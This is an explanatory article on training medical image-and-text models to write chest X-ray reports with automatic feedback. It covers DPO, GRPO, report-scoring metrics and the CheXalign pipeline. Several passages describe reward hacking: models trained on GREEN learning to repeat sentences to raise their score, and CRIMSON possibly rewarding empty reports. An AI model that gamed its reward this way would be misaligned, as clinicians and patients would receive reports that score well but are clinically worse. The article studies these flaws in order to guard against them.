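# Automatic feedback in place of clinician labels: reward design for medical image-and-text models and its limits

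## What preference training is and why medical labels are scarce

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. One much-studied medical use is drafting the report that accompanies a scan. The model receives a chest X-ray, often with a line on why the doctor ordered it, and describes what the image shows. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model, train it on example reports, and then train it further on feedback about the reports it produces. Radiologists are the natural people to give that feedback, but few have the time, so researchers have turned to automatic judges, which score or rank answers without a person. A judge can be a formula, a small trained model or a large language model.

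An automatic judge may replace part of the radiologist's work, or it may only shift that work to others, such as the people who wrote the old reports it relies on or those who have to check its judgments. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because large public collections pair these images with radiologists' reports. The results may not carry over to other scans or tasks.

### Supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

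Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. For an input $x$ (the image and the prompt) and a report $y$ that consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (words or pieces of words), training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and each term is the log probability the model gives to the next token of the example, given the input and all previous tokens. The sum is small when the model gives the radiologist's exact words a high probability.

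The sum measures how well the model predicts the radiologist's words, not whether its diagnosis is right. Suppose the radiologist wrote "no left pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the left lung. A model that expects "small" instead of "no" gets only one of the four words wrong, but its diagnosis is wrong. Another model might favour "the left pleural space is clear", which is just as true, but the sum penalises it for nearly every word. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* that, as a result, fine-tuned report models absorb the stock phrases of the hospitals in their training data and often do much worse on reports from elsewhere.

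The formula also has no term for what the model should avoid. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on text models in which fine-tuning raised the probability of bad answers along with that of good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a more extreme result from a street-navigation task, in which the test replaced the compass directions used in training with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. The gap may not be the same size in radiology, which is a very different task. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) finds that training for many recent medical models still starts with fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning.

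### From human preferences to AI judges

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Learning from human preferences relies on this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine answers. These choices and rankings yield preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same input, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected).

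Both projects then used the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ a number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards. The reward model scores each answer at this stage, so a person no longer has to.

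In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic went further and used a model to replace most of the people who made the comparisons, though people still provided the labels for helpfulness. They wrote roughly ten principles in ordinary language and had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers. In the second stage, which they named reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and they trained a reward model on those picks. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

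Radiology is a harder case because the truth of a report depends on the image, whereas a language model can often recognise a harmful answer from the text alone. Hein and colleagues note that a good judge of image and text together is difficult to obtain. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but with little bias, and AI preferences as less noisy but more biased. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but collecting more labels from a biased judge repeats errors in the same direction.

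### How feedback changes the model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solved for $r$, this gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between new and old probability, plus a term that depends only on the input. That extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, which leaves a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

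$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta \rho(y_w) - \beta \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The input is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$, and the rejected answer is $y_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the fine-tuned model. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the starting model did. $\sigma$ is the function defined above, the logarithms are natural, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the model in training is kept close to the starting model.

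In an example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen report has a log-ratio of +2, so the model now assigns it about 7.4 times its initial probability. The rejected report has a log-ratio of −1, so its probability is about 0.37 times the initial value. The margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85.

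DPO uses only the judge's choice of which report is better. Its formula treats a pair in which one report misses a collapsed lung the same way as a pair that differs in a trivial phrase, and a pair with reversed labels pushes the model just as strongly in the wrong direction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the scores themselves. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same input, the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

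$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a cap on the size of each update. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate the expected reward, but this method uses the group's average reward instead.

For rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141 and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (This divides by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±1.22.) Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same advantages. GRPO therefore scales small differences up to the same size as large ones, including differences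 too small for the judge to measure reliably. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The drift penalty is explicit in the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(r(x, y)\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the new model writes. With $\beta = 0.1$, a report whose log-ratio is +2 loses 0.2 from its reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers. DPO has the penalty built in through $\beta$. In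 GRPO it is a separate term, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations leave it out.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues first trained their chest X-ray model, UniRG-CXR, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They restored the penalty at a strength of 0.03 once the reward included a language model's count of clinical errors, to avoid over-optimising that count. Because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model, it restrains the model from correcting a diagnosis as much as from exploiting a flaw in the error count. It can therefore slow the damage from a bad reward but cannot fix the reward.

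### Why radiologists' preferences are scarce

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference for ordinary text costs about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI preference costs less than one cent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human preference and 6 cents for an AI one, leaving out the extra cost of experts. Neither estimate covers radiologists. Hein and colleagues call the cost of radiologists' preferences at scale "prohibitive" but give no figure.

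One of their training sets held about 148,000 cases, with four draft reports for each. A radiologist who could look at the image, read the four drafts and choose the best and worst in one minute, which is optimistic, would need nearly 2,500 hours for the whole set, more than a full-time working year. A rich company could pay for that once, but it would have to pay again for each new kind of scan, and perhaps for each new model, because a new model's drafts contain different mistakes. Even small evaluations are slow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that four radiologists spent three months on theirs.

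Those hours also compete with patient care. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and put spending on outsourcing, extra sessions and temporary staff at £362 million. The gap equals more than 2,300 full-time doctors and could reach 40% by 2030, according to *UK Radiology Workforce Gap Widens*, a trade report on the census. The shortage is far worse in some other countries. Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015, according to a figure cited in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019).

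### The public chest X-ray collections

Reports that radiologists have already written are much easier to obtain than clinician labels. A typical report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which summarizes what matters most. Research on automatic feedback uses the report a radiologist wrote in ordinary clinical work as the reference report for that image.

| Collection | Contents | Origin |
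|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images, 227,835 reports | Emergency patients at one Boston hospital, 2011–2016 |
| CheXpert Plus | 223,462 image-report pairs from 187,711 studies | 64,725 patients |
| ReXGradient | 140,000 public studies for training, 10,000 private ones for testing | Test studies from 67 US sites |
| IU-Xray (also Open-I) | 7,470 images, 3,955 reports | Indiana University |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 frontal images with 14 yes-or-no labels | 30,805 patients; released by the US National Institutes of Health |

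The IU-Xray counts come from *REVA-PO* (2026); Johnson and colleagues give slightly higher counts. MIMIC-CXR is the dominant dataset in the field. Its images and reports are free to use, but researchers must first take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement.

Radiology reports are imperfect reference answers because radiologists routinely compare a scan with earlier ones. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) gives an average of 3.5 studies per patient in MIMIC-CXR. A report may correctly state that "the effusion has decreased," but no model could derive this from a single image.

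MIMIC-CXR's 14 disease labels are a step further from the image, because rule-based software extracted them from the reports. To check the software, a radiologist labeled 687 reports by hand. Johnson and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged mentions that are correct with the share of true mentions found and have a maximum of 1. The software scored 0.97 for mentions of pleural effusion and 0.46 for mentions of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened middle of the chest). It scored only about 0.5 for detecting when a radiologist was unsure about pneumonia.

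### What "without human annotation" can mean

Papers in this area often advertise training without human annotation or feedback. The phrase covers three arrangements, which rely on different amounts of clinical work.

Doing without clinician labels may mean that nobody collected new ones. Hein and colleagues use a reference-based judge, which scores each draft by comparing it with a known good answer, in this case the report already on file. The method still depends on radiologists, who wrote those reports years earlier as part of patient care, and it works only where such records exist.

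In other projects, a model judged the answers, so nobody had to label them for the task at hand. Constitutional AI did this for harmlessness. The judging model can work without a reference answer, in which case its judgment depends on the information it is given and what it learned earlier from people. It can also compare the answer with an existing report.

The phrase can also mean training with no answer key at all. Training then uses only inputs and takes its signal from the model's own outputs, for example from how far they agree. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes such self-reward separately from trained reward models and fixed rules. Because no clinician's judgment enters the signal, it can be the same whether the outputs agree on a wrong answer or a right one.

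All three arrangements train on a proxy reward, a number that stands in for clinical quality, so they are exposed to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart's original version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular wording, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In training, this happens as reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises but clinical quality does not. Unlike in overfitting, the model scores better on new cases as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

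## Choosing a score for medical reports

Both DPO and GRPO need an automatic judge. For radiology reports, the judge is usually a score that compares a draft, known as the candidate report, with the reference report. Some scores count shared words, while others use a language model to list clinical errors. An invented pair of reports shows how far apart their results can be:

- Reference: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."
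- Candidate: "No left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."

The candidate denies the fluid around the left lung, which is the only abnormality, and gets everything else right. (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.)

### Scores that compare wording

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures what share of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference, for sequences of one to four words. The candidate above has ten words, and nine of them match, because the reference contains "no" only once. Eight of the nine two-word sequences match, as do seven of the eight three-word sequences and six of the seven four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

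$$\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{1/4} = 0.6^{1/4} \approx 0.88$$

A candidate also loses points if it is shorter than the reference. The maximum score is 1, so this report does very well even though its most important statement is false. "There is a little fluid beside the left lung" is true, but it scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

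BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This gives credit for paraphrases such as "cardiac silhouette" for "heart size", but "no" is still only one word in a ten-word sentence, so a false denial lowers the score only slightly. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole sentences, so the order of the findings does not matter.

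### Scores that extract findings

CheXbert is a small language model that reads a report and marks which of 14 observations it mentions, such as pleural effusion, pneumonia or a fracture. CheXbert F1 compares the marks for the candidate report with those for the reference report. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, published scores are not always comparable, because some papers use all 14 observations and others only five common ones. Papers also differ in whether they pool all the labels (micro-average) or average the F1 of each label (macro-average), which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones.

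In the example, the reference has a positive label for effusion and the candidate does not, so the F1 is 0. That is sensible, but the labels contain little detail. If the candidate had reported a large effusion on the right, its labels would have matched the reference's perfectly.

RadGraph F1 uses more of the text. A trained extractor turns each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as "effusion" with the label "present", and whose edges are relations, such as "effusion" located at "pleural". *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of two F1 values, one for matching nodes and one for matching edges. A plausible extraction finds eight entities in the example reference and seven in the candidate. Six match, but "effusion" does not, because it is present in one report and absent in the other.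 The entity F1 is then 2 × 6 / (8 + 7) = 0.80. If three relations match out of five in the reference and four in the candidate, their F1 is 0.67, and the final score is about 0.73. The false denial lowers the score, but the correct statements about normal findings offset most of the loss.

The extractor also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 for its extractor and concludes that even a faithful report would score well below 1. Published report models typically score only 0.15 to 0.49.

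RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a comparison of CheXbert's internal vectors. It puts the four on a common scale and adds them using weights its developers chose to predict radiologists' error counts, so a lower value is better. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) uses RadCliQ as its reward because it matches expert opinion more closely. However, RadCliQ has the weaknesses of its component scores, and its single number does not show which finding was wrong.

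### Scores that count errors

GREEN uses a language model with about 7 billion parameters to compare the two reports. The model counts matched findings and six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison. It also sorts the errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. The score uses only the significant errors:

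$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

If nothing matches, the score is 0. In the example, the absent pneumothorax and the normal heart count as two matches and the missing effusion as one significant error, so GREEN is 2/3, or 0.67. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained the model on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated. GPT-4's annotations thus replaced radiologists' judgments about which errors matter, and radiologists only checked the result on much smaller sets.

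CRIMSON weights errors by severity. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, worked out the rules for this with heart and lung radiologists. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight:

| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Cervical rib |
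| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

The weights depend on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the aorta has weight 0 in a 75-year-old but may have weight 0.5 in a 25-year-old. Normal findings do not count, because radiologists differ in how many of them they write down.

A matched finding $i$ with weight $w_i$ earns full credit if its details are right. Each significant error of detail, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to a penalty $E_i$. The total credit is

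$$C = \sum_{i} w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}$$

With $E_{\text{false}}$ as the summed weight of the invented findings and $W_{\text{ref}}$ as the summed weight of the findings in the reference, the score is

$$\text{CRIMSON} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } C \ge E_{\text{false}} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{A}{1 + A}, \quad A = E_{\text{false}} - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

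If the reference contains nothing of weight, a candidate without invented findings scores 1, and any other candidate falls under the negative formula.

Suppose the reference report lists an urgent pneumothorax (1.0) and an effusion (0.5). The candidate report includes the effusion, omits the pneumothorax and adds a false nodule (0.5). Then $C$ = 0.5, $E_{\text{false}}$ = 0.5 and $W_{\text{ref}}$ = 1.5, so the score is (0.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 0. A blank normal template, which lists no abnormalities, also scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because radiologists often start from such a template, and correcting a draft with a negative score would probably take longer than filling in the template. If the candidate also put the effusion on the wrong side, the credit for the effusion would fall to 0.25 and the score to −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.2.

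The weights also create some questionable trade-offs. Without the invented nodule, the candidate would score 0.33 despite missing the pneumothorax. A report that found the pneumothorax, missed the effusion and invented the nodule would score the same, although it is much safer for the patient. On a normal scan, one invented nodule lowers the score from 1 to −0.33, a far larger drop than in the case above.

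All these scores compare two texts, so they don't penalize a finding that is missing from both. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference-free score that checks the report against the image. A vision-language model answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings (is it present, and is the chest free of it), and the score rewards claims that match the answers. The score's agreement with radiologists depends heavily on that model. With a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma, the score ranked 73% of report pairs in the same order as radiologists did, but with a 4-billion-parameter version it did so for only 43%, which is worse than guessing. Even with the larger model, 23% of radiologists' own reports scored lower than an empty report.

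### How closely the scores track radiologists

Researchers usually test a score by checking whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. The common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that they order 80% of pairs the same way.

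The standard test set is ReXVal, which has 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. The candidates are real reports on other patients, not model outputs, and each was picked for a high value on one of four automatic scores. Baharoon and colleagues measured the correlation (tau) between each score they tested and the number of significant errors, separately for the four groups of 50 candidates. Across the groups, tau was between 0.61 and 0.71 for CRIMSON and between 0.62 and 0.70 for GREEN, so the test does not separate the two. BLEU ranged from 0.13 to 0.52.

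RadCliQ reached only 0.12 to 0.35 in that analysis, but *ReFINE* (2024) reports 0.63 for it on ReXVal. Different groupings and error counts may explain part of the gap. The higher figure may also be inflated, since *FineRadScore* (2024) notes that RadCliQ was trained on part of ReXVal.

Baharoon and colleagues built two further tests themselves. RadJudge has 30 hand-made cases, three in each of ten categories, for which three radiologists agreed on the right ranking of the candidates. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10, and the other scores passed at most 8. Several categories, such as sensitivity to the patient's age and no credit for normal findings, match CRIMSON's design rules. The result therefore shows that CRIMSON follows its rules and that three radiologists agree with those rules in these cases, but it is weak evidence that CRIMSON is better on ordinary reports.

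In RadPref, three radiologists rated 100 pairs of candidate reports from 1 to 5. CRIMSON came closest to the radiologists' preferences among the scores that Baharoon and colleagues compared, with a tau of 0.64. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that figure and introduced a score, also called RadMatch, that equalled it. This score uses a language model to extract the findings from each report, match them and grade the differences.

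The table compares the scores on several test sets. The first column, from Schwartz and colleagues, gives the percentage of pairs of ReXVal reports on the same image that each score ranked in the same order as the radiologists. It excludes ties, so chance is 50%. The other columns give Kendall's tau from Corbière and colleagues, based on all errors for ReXVal and on significant errors for the other test sets.

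| Score | ReXVal, same image | ReXVal, all reports | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | Body CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45% | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 58% | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| CheXbert F1 | 59% | – | – | – | – |
| RadGraph F1 | 65% | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | – | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 74% | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 77% | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

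RadMatch leads in all four columns reported by its developers, with 0.79, 0.52, 0.63 and 0.45. Its elaborate procedure does not explain the lead, because Corbière and colleagues got 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert by simply asking the same language model for the number of significant errors. The procedure does add a record that a radiologist can check finding by finding.

RadEvalExpert matters most for training, because three report models generated its 624 candidates. Every score in the table does much worse there than on ReXVal. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, with a tau of 0.18 for GREEN and 0.01 for RadGraph F1 against all errors. Counting the statements in both reports, without checking any of them, reached a tau of 0.26.

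On ReXVal, the candidate report's word count alone has a tau of 0.59, close to GREEN's 0.63, because longer reports have more room for errors. Schwartz and colleagues compare only reports about the same image, which removes the differences between easy and difficult cases. CRIMSON and GREEN still clearly outperform the simpler scores in that comparison, which suggests that they measure more than length.

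Radiologists also disagree with each other. Ostmeier and colleagues found that two radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same ReXVal report differed by 0.83 on average, while GREEN's count differed from a radiologist's by 1.02. *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out that ReXVal gives only the counts and not the reasons for calling an error significant. A score can therefore match the counts without reflecting the radiologists' reasoning.

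The results may not carry over to other scans. CRIMSON's rules are specific to chest X-rays, and its tau for CT scans of the chest and abdomen was 0.35, although the tau between two radiologists was only 0.40. GREEN's tau fell to 0.16. A different prompt or judge model may help. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna and Wilkens, 2026) reports improving on GREEN's correlation by up to 26% on test sets with several types of scan.

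### Why agreement on fixed reports is not enough

A correlation describes only the reports in the test set, but a model trained to maximise a score moves towards whatever kind of text the score favours, including kinds absent from the test set. ReXVal consists of reports that radiologists wrote for real patients. These reports are seldom repetitive and never blank, so testing on them cannot show how a score treats repetitive or blank reports.

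Corbière and colleagues tested repetition by pasting a second copy of each ReXVal candidate after the first. GREEN's average rose by 0.08, although the reports contained nothing new. Under GREEN's formula, if the example candidate repeated its two true sentences and GREEN's model counted them again, the score would rise from 2/3 to 4/5. In the test, though, GREEN's tau with the radiologists' error counts rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, because repetition raised the scores of all the reports and left their order much the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out this kind of flaw, and models trained on GREEN have learned to repeat themselves.

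Schwartz and colleagues tried the opposite extreme and compared an empty report with the output of MAIRA-2, a public report model, on 150 studies. Counting ties as half, the empty report won 91% of the time on BERTScore, 55% on CRIMSON, 21% on CheXbert F1 and 11% on GREEN. The BERTScore result is plainly a defect. The CRIMSON result is harder to interpret, because a draft with more errors than correct findings may really be worse than an empty report. By RadMatch's count, MAIRA-2 made 2.28 significant errors per report on MIMIC-CXR, only slightly fewer than the 2.53 for a fixed normal template. As a reward, however, CRIMSON could teach a cautious model that reporting nothing is often the safest choice.

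GRPO compares drafts of the same report, while a tau over all reports mostly compares reports on different patients. A score can therefore get a high tau by separating difficult cases from easy ones and still be poor at ranking drafts. The drafts may also differ by less than the score's noise. When Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON five times on the same ReXVal pairs, only 62% of the scores stayed the same, and a report's score typically varied by about 0.04. GRPO magnifies this random variation when the drafts are nearly equal.

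### What each score offers as a reward

Scoring speed matters more in training than in testing. Gundersen and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 512 images per step and eight drafts per image, so they had to score about 1.2 million reports. They ran 32 copies of RadCliQ in parallel so that scoring would not hold up training. RadMatch takes about 0.6 seconds per chest X-ray report when it processes reports in batches on two consumer graphics cards, so scoring that many reports would take more than eight days.

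Better judgment can be cheap, though. Huang and colleagues used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, to check whether each statement in one report is supported by the other. On RadEvalExpert, this method reached a tau of 0.40 for all errors, more than twice GREEN's, at less than three cents per 100 reports. The whole training run would cost roughly $300, plus the cost of splitting the reports into statements.

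All seven scores in the table need a reference report and inherit its omissions.

| Score | Cost and speed | Clinical content | Other blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Almost free, immediate | None | False denials; true statements in other words |
| BERTScore | Small model, fast | Only through similar wording | False denials; often prefers an empty report |
| CheXbert F1 | Small model, fast | 14 observations | Side, size and severity; anything outside the 14 |
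| RadGraph F1 | Small model, but reads reports one at a time | Findings, locations and whether they are present | Extraction errors; treats trivial and dangerous mistakes alike |
| RadCliQ | Several small models; needs parallel copies | A blend of the four scores above | Those of its parts; does not show what was wrong |
| GREEN | 7-billion-parameter model on local hardware; same result each time | Six error types, significant or not | Repetition raises it; all significant errors weigh the same |
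| CRIMSON | A GPT-5.2 call per report, or a smaller local copy; results vary between runs | Abnormal findings, weighted by urgency, age and reason for the scan | Normal statements that answer the doctor's question; rules made for chest X-rays |

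## Building preference pairs from reports radiologists have already written

CheXalign, the method of Hein and colleagues, uses the reports in MIMIC-CXR to turn a score into preference pairs.

### The CheXalign pipeline

Hein and colleagues started from two fine-tuned chest X-ray models, CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and its stronger successor CheXagent-2 (3 billion). For each training image, the model generates four reports, sampling each word from its own probabilities, so the four usually differ. The judge, either GREEN or BERTScore, then scores each draft against the reference report. The highest-scoring draft becomes the chosen report, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the other two go unused. The method discards an image if all four drafts have the same score. This removed 1.6% of CheXagent's 80,000 training images with GREEN, but only 0.04% with BERTScore, which seldom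 gives two different texts the same score. The model then trains once on all the pairs.

Suppose the reference report for one image reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mildly enlarged heart. No pneumothorax. No consolidation." (Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia.) The drafts and counts below are invented:

| Draft | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN | Use |
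|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax or consolidation." | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Chosen |
| "Mildly enlarged heart. No pneumothorax." | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | None |
| "Heart size is normal. No effusion, pneumothorax or consolidation." | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | None |
| "Heart size is normal. Left lower lobe consolidation. No effusion or pneumothorax." | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | Rejected |

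Training on this pair teaches the model to report the effusion and to stop inventing the consolidation. It teaches the model almost nothing about the heart, because both reports wrongly call the heart normal and that sentence's effects on the two log-ratios in the DPO formula largely cancel. The only draft that correctly described the heart is not in the pair. If all four drafts had missed the enlarged heart, no choice among them could have corrected the mistake.

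Hein and colleagues also kept the image encoder, the part of the model that turns the X-ray into numbers, fixed. Training could change how the model used the visual information, but could not make the encoder extract more of it.

Neither judge receives the image, but both can still tell that the last draft is worse than the first, because a radiologist has already looked at the image and written down what it shows. Instead of reading an X-ray, the judge only has to compare two short texts, which existing scores can do at least roughly.

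### Five ways to train on the same feedback

Hein and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods:

| Method | Data it needs | Frozen copy of the starting model | Effect on the model | Training time relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Widens the gap between chosen and rejected reports | 1.0 |
| Length-controlled DPO | Pairs | Yes | The same, with less weight on preferences that favour longer reports | 1.0 |
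| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | Pairs | Yes | Moves the gap towards a fixed size | 1.0 |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) | Single reports marked good or bad | Yes | Raises good reports and lowers bad ones separately | 2.2 |
| ORPO (Odds-Ratio Preference Optimization) | Pairs | No | Keeps imitating the chosen report and penalises the rejected one | 0.7 |

Length-controlled DPO adds a term to the margin inside $\sigma$:

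$$\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l) + \lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a report and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. In the earlier example the margin was 0.3. If the chosen report is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one and $\lambda$ = 0.01, the margin becomes 0.5. The strength of the update is proportional to $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, which falls from 0.43 to 0.38. A chosen report that is shorter than the rejected one gets a stronger update.

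IPO minimises the squared difference between the actual gap and a target:

$$\left(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 1$, the setting that worked best, the target gap is 0.5. The gap in the earlier example was already 3, so IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. IPO is therefore less likely to push a small or mistaken preference to an extreme.

KTO compares each report's log-ratio with the model's average divergence from its starting point, so a good report doesn't have to be paired with a bad one. This suits data that hospitals might collect during routine work, such as whether a radiologist accepted or discarded a draft. CheXalign split every pair into two examples for KTO. ORPO applies the fine-tuning loss to the chosen report and adds a penalty that depends on the odds of the chosen report relative to the rejected one.

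### What the training achieved

The table gives results on the MIMIC-CXR test set. Each cell shows the GREEN score, then the average of four CheXbert F1 values (micro and macro, each over 14 and over five observations) on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and method | GREEN as judge | BERTScore as judge |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before training | 0.249 / 47.9 | 0.249 / 47.9 |
| DPO | 0.325 / 51.4 | 0.285 / 53.7 |
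| Length-controlled DPO | 0.320 / 48.1 | 0.283 / 53.0 |
| IPO | 0.326 / 49.3 | 0.283 / 53.8 |
| KTO | 0.328 / 51.7 | 0.304 / 54.6 |
| ORPO | 0.322 / 51.5 | 0.291 / 53.1 |
| CheXagent-2 before training | 0.326 / 55.1 | 0.326 / 55.1 |
| DPO | 0.387 / 56.4 | 0.352 / 55.0 |

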